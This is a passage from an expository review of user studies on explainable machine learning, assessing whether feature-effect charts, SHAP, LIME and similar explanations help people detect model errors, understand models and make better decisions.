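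Even an expert who read every chart correctly would miss some mistakes. The lender's scores exactly match the share of each group who repaid, so neither of its PDPs looks implausible. Some of its decisions are still wrong, because some people repay and others with the same income and debts don't. Charts are more likely to reveal a mistake when the model has learned something false about a feature, such as that strong wind makes people cycle more, because the false pattern then appears in the curve.

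### Bicycle rentals in strong wind

Kruschel and colleagues asked 42 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from features such as temperature, wind speed and time of day, with the help of an additive model and its contribution curves. The participants were recruited online from jobs that involve making decisions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced odd patterns, including higher predicted demand in high winds.

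Participants first practised on 16 cases. For each one, they saw the model's forecast and the curves, entered their own forecast, and then received feedback on how accurate both forecasts were. Half could question a chat assistant about the charts, and the other half could consult fixed written answers. All participants then made forecasts for new cases without feedback or assistance and took two eight-question quizzes, one on how the model behaves in particular ranges of a feature and one on identifying the range in which it makes a substantial error.

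| Measure | Chat assistant | Written answers | Everyone | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 50% | 47% | about 48% | 20% by guessing |
| Error regions | 34% | 31% | about 33% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error of forecasts | 100.7 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 120.6 for the model |

The understanding questions had five options and the error questions had six, so the scores need correcting for guessing:

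understanding: (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.35

error regions: (0.33 − 0.17) / 0.83 ≈ 0.20

On average, participants knew the answers to fewer than three of the eight questions about the model's behaviour and fewer than two of the eight about its errors.

Chat and written help did not differ significantly on any measure. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but that seems too confident with about 21 people per group. Judging by the reported t-values, the chat assistant could have raised the score on each quiz by ten percentage points or lowered it by several.

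The scores were clearly above chance, but the charts may not be the reason. Everyone saw the charts and received feedback. Participants could have learned a good deal about the errors from the feedback alone, because the researchers had chosen eight of the 16 practice cases from the regions where the weakened model was most distorted. A participant who noticed that the model was far off in windy hours could answer a question about wind without looking at the curve. After practice, the researchers removed the feedback and assistance but apparently not the charts, so participants may also have looked up some answers about the model's behaviour.

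The participants' own forecasts beat the model's by a wide margin (p < .001), but this is weak evidence that they knew where it went wrong. Averaging two independent estimates often gives a better one than either alone. Suppose a participant's unaided forecasts would be off by 158 rentals on average, much worse than the model's 120.6. If the two sets of errors are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, a participant who always splits the difference between the two forecasts will have an average error of

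½ × √(120.6² + 158²) ≈ 99.4

Participants achieved almost exactly that, and doing so requires no knowledge of where the model fails. They would need to see the model's forecasts, which they apparently could. Kruschel and colleagues caution that accurate forecasts are not direct evidence of understanding the model. They plan a larger study that varies the charts, the assistance and the feedback separately.

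People can also misjudge the boundaries of a region that software has pointed out to them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested slice discovery algorithms, which look for groups of images that a model handles badly. Participants could find a description that fitted most images in a group, but the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same group. The same could easily happen with tabular data. Someone who sees the bicycle model fail on windy winter mornings might blame the wind, the season or the hour. Kruschel and colleagues' quiz asked about ranges of single features, so it did not test whether people could identify such combinations.

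### Faults in the training data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether professionals would notice several sources of false patterns other than scarce data. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into an exercise with census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model and answered questions about them. Six used an additive model with its contribution curves, and five used SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees. Both groups had a global importance ranking, feature-effect charts and local explanations.

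| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict present-day incomes | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

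The scoring was lenient because it counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Noticing the last two problems also depends more on professional experience than on the charts. Across the other four, participants noticed a problem in 11 of 44 opportunities (25%).

In the age fault, the replaced values made the predicted income spike at 38. The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, so to spot the fault, a reader had to find it odd that people would earn more at 38 than at 37 or 39. One participant who saw the spike commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

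Still, a chart was probably the best way to catch this fault. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data, which presumably contained the same replaced ages, so their accuracy would not have revealed it.

People may find it harder to notice a fault unprompted than to recognise it when asked. The data-error task in the simulated-user study asked directly about filled-in ages, and people who saw SHAP or additive-model charts answered correctly about two-thirds of the time.

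Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw charts of the same models. For about half of them, they rearranged the feature names in the importance ranking and the local explanations so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the charts, and they considered the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably for deployment.

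Many participants did not know what the charts displayed. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis of a feature-effect chart, and another 7.5% gave a partly accurate answer. Another 43% just repeated the axis title, and nearly half did not understand the axis. Explaining the axis is hard, and a person who can't explain its units may still notice a strange spike in a curve. But someone who mistakes the score for the model's prediction, as many did, could easily misjudge the spike's size.

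People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower ratings for deployment. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar contrast among 23 data scientists. Novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

### Judging one prediction at a time

A data fault can distort many predictions in the same way, but a single wrong prediction may leave no visible pattern. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether a local explanation helps people spot single wrong predictions. Their 480 online participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and estimated what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing one of four ranges from "under 25%" to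 "over 75%". The correct answers came from a separate group's ratings. Some participants saw a neural network's prediction, and some saw highlights on the words and phrases it had treated as toxic, a form of local feature attribution.

The researchers deliberately included many comments that the network got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the comments in the study, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. Participants therefore could not do well just by trusting it, and a useful explanation had to help them reject the network's wrong answers.

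| Shown with the comment | Correct | Matched the network | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% |

Adding highlights made practically no difference to accuracy for people who saw the prediction, and two other styles of highlighting did no better. The researchers planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. Seeing the prediction made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

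The highlights did change which mistakes people made. People who saw only the highlights missed more toxic comments than those who had no help (p = .004), but wrongly labeled fewer harmless ones as toxic (p = .034). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and neglected the rest. The network highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so when it missed an insult, there was no highlight for people to question. Feature attributions in general have this weakness, because they show the evidence a model used, and some errors come from evidence it did not use, such as the number of bedrooms in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment formula.

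*BiasX* (2023) reports a better result with written explanations of the bias a post implies. In a study of more than 450 people, these explanations helped participants detect subtly toxic posts. Carton and colleagues suggest that judging how other people will take suspicious words is harder than finding them. The *BiasX* result fits this suggestion, because a written explanation can describe what the words imply, while a highlight only marks where they are.

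In Carton and colleagues' sample, the network was wrong far more often than usual. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, kept the models' errors at their natural rate. Each of 300 online participants judged 50 people, predicting either who had a high income or which defendants would reoffend within two years. The models were right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. A third of the participants saw no model predictions, a third saw only the predictions, and a third saw the predictions with if-then rules from Anchors. After each case, all participants learned whether they had been right.

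Participants followed the models' correct predictions more often than the wrong ones (p < .001), and the rules made no significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that people recognised some of the errors, but a similar gap can arise even if nobody looks at the predictions. People who judged reoffending without a model were right 64% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would have matched 64% of its correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. The analysis left out participants who saw no predictions. Comparing them with the others would have shown how much of the gap came from people's own judgement of the cases.

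Getting more cases right than the model is a stricter test, because people have to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the model's predictions outperformed it. Thirteen of them were judging reoffending, where the model performed worse, and ten of those 13 were shown no rules.

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, found an improvement when they combined several explanations. They asked 30 people with experience in data science to judge predictions about 12 hospital patients with COVID-19. A random forest had predicted whether each patient would develop acute kidney injury, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants said whether they thought each prediction was accurate, then answered again as the researchers added more explanations:

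1. a break-down plot, which is a local attribution like SHAP except that it adds the features in a single order
2. a ceteris paribus curve for the feature with the largest contribution
3. SHAP values and a ceteris paribus curve for another feature

Permutation importance and PDPs of the two most important features were available throughout.

Accuracy rose from 52.2% after the first explanation to 65.8% after the last (p = .002). Some of this gain came from people answering "I don't know" less often. Those answers counted as incorrect, and their share fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Excluding them, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 69.4%.

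No group judged the same patients three times without new charts, so the remaining gain could come from the explanations or from having more time to think. The choice of patients may also have helped. Three experts first judged 24 patients with all the explanations in view, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most, so the full set of charts may have been clearer for these patients than for most. Even so, accuracy fell for one patient when participants saw the first ceteris paribus curve, and for another when they saw the final charts.

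This is one of the few studies of error detection in which people could consult PDPs, but it can't isolate their effect because everyone had them from the start. Participants said the first ceteris paribus curve had influenced them most in 28% of their judgements, and comparing local and global explanations in 19%. Of the 21 people who commented on possible drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

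Doubting the forest's predictions would be less useful in a hospital than the balanced test suggests. The forest was right for about 90% of patients overall, so someone who could judge whether its predictions were right with only 66% accuracy would make fewer mistakes by accepting them all.

### Explaining errors with the true outcome

Lucic and colleagues responded to LIME's failure to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones by building the true outcome into the explanation. They worked with a large Dutch retailer and a model that forecast each store's sales from 45 features. They counted a forecast as a large error if it was off by more than

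Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than Q₁ and a quarter are larger than Q₃. About 4% of forecasts met this definition.

To explain a large error, their program takes the five features that LIME ranks highest. It replaces each feature's value with random ones from the range typical of good forecasts, rerunning the model each time. It keeps the altered cases whose forecasts come close enough to the store's real sales, then calculates a "reasonable range" for each feature: its average in those cases, plus or minus one standard deviation. The user sees these ranges next to the store's actual values, and whether each feature raises or lowers the forecast. In one example, advertising costs were 18,161 and the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322.

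In a study with university researchers and employees of the retailer, 44 people saw such tables and judged whether each of two forecasts would turn out to be a large error. For both forecasts, 84.1% answered correctly. When asked how to change the inputs to turn a large error into a reasonable forecast, 75.0% answered correctly. These scores have no baseline because the 31 people in the comparison group did not get the same questions. Lucic and colleagues had tried the questions on people without the tables and found that the questions confused them.

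The questions also required little more than comparing numbers. In the paper's example, all five values lie outside their ranges, so a participant only has to check each row to conclude that the forecast went wrong. Treating five out-of-range values as a sign of a large error would work badly on the retailer's ordinary forecasts. All five values were out of range for 48% of large errors, but also for 24% of reasonable forecasts. Because large errors are rare, 10,000 forecasts would include about 192 large errors with all five values out of range and 2,304 reasonable forecasts with the same pattern. A manager who flagged all of these as large errors would be wrong 92% of the time.

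A more basic obstacle to using the tables as a warning is that the program needs the real sales figures to calculate the ranges so, as Lucic and colleagues make clear, it can explain an error only in hindsight. The tables may still help an analyst investigate last month's failures. People who saw the tables agreed more strongly that they understood why the model makes large errors, but they did not trust the model more or become more willing to use it.

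### Why some mistakes are easier to find

The type of error probably explains some of the differences between these studies. Most people know that wind discourages cycling, so a curve that rises with wind speed looks wrong. Few people have such firm expectations about which defendants will reoffend, or how a crowd will react to a borderline comment. A chart is also more useful when the error depends on a single feature than when it comes from an unusual combination of features or from something the model ignores.

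People also need a reason to look for errors. Kruschel and colleagues told participants that the model was imperfect and that the rental firm had had trouble with inaccurate forecasts, then asked directly about the model's errors. Kaur and colleagues asked how age was related to income and left the data scientists to notice the spike themselves. This may be part of why most of them missed the fault, even though it was visible in the chart. But a warning can't help much if people don't know what to look for. Carton and colleagues also told participants that the network was "not entirely reliable", and the participants' accuracy did not improve. Showing people examples of errors may work better, as it possibly did for the participants in Jalali and colleagues' study who saw misclassified homes.

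Finally, a person can correct the model only where it makes mistakes that they would not make themselves. Carton and colleagues argue that explanations can help most when a person and a model are about equally accurate but fail on different cases. Suppose both are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong on 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3), so a person who always knew whether to trust the model or themselves could reach 91%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the person cannot do better than 70%, however well they use the model. A good explanation of the model's behaviour does not change this limit, because it gives the person no new information about the cases that both get wrong.

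## Whether understanding a model improves decisions

Someone who knows the first lender's formula can predict all its decisions, but still can't tell which high earners with large debts will repay. Many researchers still hope that people who understand a model will use it better, following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. To test this, they have to measure people's decisions as well as their answers to questions about the model.

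### Predicting advice and using it

Buçinca and colleagues (2020), whose study is discussed in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), ran two online experiments on judging the fat content of food, using the same AI and the same explanations. In one, participants used an explanation to predict what the AI would recommend. In the other, participants made the nutrition decisions themselves with the AI's help. The results of the first experiment did not predict those of the second.

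When people have to predict the AI's recommendation, the correct answer is whatever the AI recommends, and the explanation is their best clue to it. When people make the decision themselves, they can already see the recommendation. They only have to judge whether it is right, and they can ignore the explanation.

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help with decisions when they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an explanation highlights the avocado in a photo of a salad, a person can check the photo. A SHAP chart of a loan application doesn't let a person check whether the applicant will repay.

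### Knowledge of the subject

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, measured understanding and decisions in the same people. In one experiment, 782 participants judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 judged whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

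A control group saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw one of four explanations:

- feature importance
- feature contributions, a form of local feature attribution
- the most similar known cases
- counterfactuals

Each participant made 32 decisions, some on cases where the model was confident and some on cases where it was not. They gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Afterwards they answered factual questions about the model, such as which features were most and least influential, and rated their own understanding.

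Wang and Yin asked whether an explanation improves people's understanding of a model, helps them notice when it is uncertain, and calibrates their trust in it. Calibrated trust means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the model more often will reduce undertrust (rejecting correct predictions) but increase overtrust (following wrong ones).

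In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three aims than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve the calibration of trust, although many researchers think they resemble the way people explain things to each other. In the forest cover task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

Unsurprisingly, people who know little about forests can't spot a model's mistakes about them. But understanding the model should have been easier, since in Chen and colleagues' framework a reader needs no knowledge of the subject to learn how a model behaves. One possible reason it wasn't is that people find it hard to remember what a chart showed about a feature that means nothing to them.

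The extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three randomised experiments and adds a more complex model. When people knew the subject, feature contributions still met more of the aims than the other explanations did, so the earlier result was not limited to a simple model.

These experiments are good evidence that an explanation that works for one task can fail for another. They are weaker evidence that knowledge of the subject makes the difference, because the reoffending and forest-cover tasks also differ in their features and in how strongly people feel about them. They also don't show that understanding a model improves decisions. Feature contributions could teach people about the model and separately change how much they trust it. Even if the people who answered the most questions correctly also had the best-calibrated trust, paying more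 attention could explain both.

### Following the model more often

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports one of the few decision experiments in which participants could consult partial-dependence plots. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications with 11 features, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time.

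A control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also use PDPs, SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, a what-if tool and the model's path through a decision tree. One group used a dashboard and another used a chat assistant with buttons. A third used a version of this assistant that steered people towards the features they had based their first answer on. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 assistant. People in the chat groups had to open at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation, so some may never have looked at a PDP.

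As one measure of understanding, participants rated in a questionnaire how well they understood the features and the system, and how much they had learned over the ten loans. These ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button-based assistants. The paper's abstract says that conversation can lead to better understanding, but the tests give no real support for this.

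The objective measure compared the three features each participant named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The top feature in the ranking was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. In the usual version of this measure, the first feature a person names counts most:

score = (r₁ + 0.63 × r₂ + 0.5 × r₃) / 21.8

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the three named features, and 21.8 is the highest possible total. Naming the right three in the right order scores 1. Naming three at random has an expected score of 0.59, since each feature is worth six points on average.

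People who used the GPT-4 assistant scored significantly lower than the other three groups with explanations. But the score was based on which features participants said had influenced their own decisions. Someone who knew what the model relied on but disagreed with it would score low, while someone who happened to rely on the same features could score high without opening a chart. The result therefore shows that the features this group named differed more from those the model used, not necessarily that the group understood the model less.

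The effect on decisions was clearer.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the advice was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

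All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the control group at keeping a correct answer, so they relied too much on the model. The GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the group with the basic chat assistant was significantly better than the control group at accepting correct advice.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = .059). Participants who accepted all the advice would have got 70% right, more than any group averaged. With explanations, people accepted more of the advice, and the good advice they accepted roughly made up for the bad. If the model had been less accurate, accepting more of its advice could have made their decisions worse.

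Exploratory analyses found that participants' understanding, their trust and how useful they found the explanations were all associated with more overreliance. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, and note that a persuasive interface can raise trust in an untrustworthy model. Participants spent an average of 62 minutes on the study with the GPT-4 assistant and 22 without explanations, so rushing alone doesn't explain their overreliance.

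Explanations can also improve decisions just by making people follow good advice more closely. In Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, 80 online participants predicted the final grades of five Portuguese students on a scale from 0 to 20. They made a first prediction from 14 features, received a model's advice and then made a second prediction. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

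weight of advice = (second prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

Someone who ignores the advice gets 0, and someone who adopts it completely gets 1.

| Model and explanation | Average error of the advice | Error before advice | Error after advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, with the direction of each feature's effect | 4.64 | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
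| Random forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, LIME for this student | 2.90 | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, LIME for three typical students | 2.90 | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

The last explanation was meant to be global, but instead of importance scores or PDPs it used three worked examples chosen to represent the whole model. Burkart and colleagues conclude that participants used local explanations more than global ones, but the weights of 0.56 and 0.55 are practically the same, and the two groups' errors did not differ significantly. LIME for the student in question reduced the error compared with no explanation (one-sided p = .038).

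As with the bicycle forecasts, combining two estimates with unrelated errors can reduce the average error, even if people can't tell when the forest is wrong. The same calculation, using each group's weight of advice instead of an even split, gives an error of 3.86 for the group without an explanation and 3.10 for the group with LIME. Both figures are lower than the observed errors, but the gap of 0.76 is close to the observed gap of 0.81, so giving the advice more weight is enough to account for the improvement.

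Showing people how a model works may not improve their decisions if it leads them to give more weight to less accurate advice. The researchers told participants the average error of the advice, yet those who saw how the linear model worked gave its advice more weight than others gave the far more accurate forest's advice without an explanation (0.59 compared with 0.42, a significant difference). Participants did not have to answer any questions about the models, so the experiment can't show whether those who followed the advice understood the models.

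### Trust in a biased model

Following a model less can also be the better response. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations of a loan model trained on census data. The model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

Across 11 surveys, 818 participants, mostly without expertise in machine learning, each looked at seven decisions by a loan model. They said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed the output in each direction. Most of these answers could be looked up in the display. Participants also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about its fairness. Six of the surveys compared existing displays, including ELI5, which lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table.

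| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who answered more questions correctly tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28). In a statistical analysis, perceived bias accounted for this link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which multiplies to 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of comprehension. With perceived bias held constant, comprehension had no significant link with trust.

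The low comprehension score for ceteris paribus curves depends on the questions asked. Two of the three were about how much, or in which direction, the current values contributed, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are not meant to show feature importance. The curves would probably have scored higher on what-if questions, as the decision surface in Xuan and colleagues' study suggests.

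Three further experiments tested causes directly. The first added each feature's contribution to the ceteris paribus curves as a printed number. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In the second, participants saw either the biased model or one trained to approve men and women, and younger and older people, at similar rates. Participants who saw the fairer model perceived less bias and trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations more, so trust responded to a real difference between the models.

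The third experiment changed only the display. One version added ceteris paribus curves that appeared when people pointed at a feature, and the other simplified the chart by removing its axes. With the added curves, people perceived less bias and trusted the model 0.20 standard deviations more, although the model was just as biased and comprehension barely changed. A designer could therefore make an unfair model look fairer without reducing comprehension.

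It seems right to trust this model less after learning that it treats women worse. But participants only rated their trust and never had to decide whether to use the model or overrule it. Some considered the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. They may have reacted to the list of features without examining how the model used them.

### The average effect on decisions

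*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made yes-or-no decisions that had a correct answer. The effects below are differences in accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies with different tasks comparable.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
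|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first comparison mostly shows the value of a model's advice. The second isolates the effect of the explanation, which is tiny. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person with advice alone only about 53% of the time. In He and colleagues' experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

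Even the overall estimate may be too high. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The average effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

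Results varied moderately between studies, mostly because of five outliers. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag compared only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so the analysis provides little evidence about PDPs. He discusses one theory, cognitive fit, according to which people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. If so, the best type of explanation depends on the task.

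This analysis can't show whether understanding a model leads to better decisions, because Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output. It does put an upper bound on how much the average explanation could improve decisions, whether through better understanding or in some other way, at least in tasks of this kind. Some explanations may have taught people a lot about a model without noticeably affecting their decisions.

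Most studies of such questions use volunteers or online workers, and professionals might make better use of explanations. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases with the help of a model's risk score. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a similar method for decision trees did not improve their decisions. An earlier study of fraud analysts, which used a more simplified task, led to very different conclusions.

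In a second project, people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made their decisions worse, although most participants who saw these highlights thought they helped. Highlighting the passages that the paper and the reviewer's profile had in common did help. These highlights gave people information about the decision they had to make, rather than explaining the model.

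### What an explanation is worth

If the same explanation can be useful for one decision and useless for another, its value may not be a property of the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, develop this idea with decision theory. They describe a decision by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state and a utility function, which gives the payoff of each action in each state. A piece of information is worth as much as it could raise the expected payoff:

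value = (best expected payoff with the information) − (best expected payoff without it)

The first lender illustrates this. Of the 400 past borrowers, 160 repaid, so a loan officer who knew nothing about individual applicants would do best to reject everyone and would be right 60% of the time. An officer who knew each applicant's income and debt, and how often each group repaid, could be right 70% of the time. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the two features together are worth 0.10 per applicant. But an officer who knew only the applicants' incomes would also be right 70% of the time by approving all high earners, so also knowing their debts would not improve this decision.

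Now suppose a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 2 and a rejection costs nothing. Among the 200 high earners, 120 repaid and 80 defaulted, so approving them all would lose 40 (120 − 160). Approving only the 100 without large debts, of whom 70 repaid, would earn 10 (70 − 60). The officer can't make a profit without looking at debt. The lender's formula, its PDP for debt and the officer's understanding of both are the same in the two cases, but a chart that draws attention to debt can help only with the second decision.

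Guo and colleagues also prove a result similar to Chen and colleagues' proof about explanations and errors. Suppose an ideal decision-maker has the features of a case and the model's prediction, and knows how often each combination of features goes with each outcome. An explanation calculated from those features and that prediction gives this decision-maker no further help. Real people don't know all these frequencies, and an explanation can help them only by helping them notice something they would otherwise have missed.

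The researchers therefore recommend starting with the decision and calculating how much anyone could gain from using the features well. If that gain is very small, no explanation will help. The next step is to find out how much of the gain people already achieve without an explanation, and the last is to run an experiment to measure how much the explanation improves their decisions.

In a medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Making the best use of the patient's features would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the doctor could get without them. The explanations alone would raise it much less. Showing a similar patient was worth more than showing LIME or SHAP values, though Guo and colleagues warn that such rankings may not match how well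 explanations work in practice.

When a model is right 70% of the time and people do worse than that even with its help, explanations can improve accuracy just by making people defer to the model more. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to work out how much a perfect judge of the advice would gain, then measure how much of that gain people achieve. The first step would have been useful in some of the experiments above.

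### When the decision is about the model

Guo and colleagues criticise researchers for treating the ability to predict a model's output as a goal without asking what it is for. The criticism is fair when a study claims to help doctors or loan officers but tests only whether people can predict the model's output. Doctors and loan officers see the output anyway, and need to judge whether it is right.

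For an auditor, the unknown state of the world can be a fact about the model itself. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether a lender may use its model under rules that require that clearing large debts can turn a refusal into an approval. Someone who can answer what-if questions about the model can tell whether it meets this requirement, without knowing whether any particular borrower repays. This fits the decision-theoretic framework, which only requires that the question has a true answer and that the person is uncertain about it. The dispute is therefore mainly about which decisions prediction matters for.

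Being able to predict a model's behavior may be useful even when nobody has a particular decision in mind. An auditor can't test every case, so a general sense of how the model behaves may help. A test based on one decision wouldn't measure this general knowledge. Researchers would have to test people on varied questions, because people who can answer one type of question about a model often can't answer another.

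An auditor who can run the model also has less need to predict its decisions. The approval rates of 24% and 1.4% came from counting the biased loan model's decisions, which is more reliable than asking people to infer the rates from charts. Understanding the model is more useful for choosing which decisions to count. For example, a feature-effect chart might lead an auditor to check an age group or a combination of features that nobody had considered. A good test would measure how many real problems auditors find this way in a limited time.

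Even for an audit, the percentage of outputs that a person predicts correctly can be a poor measure. Someone who predicted that the biased model would reject every applicant would be correct for 98.6% of the women and 76% of the men. With equal numbers of each, that person would score 87% without having noticed that the model treats men and women differently.
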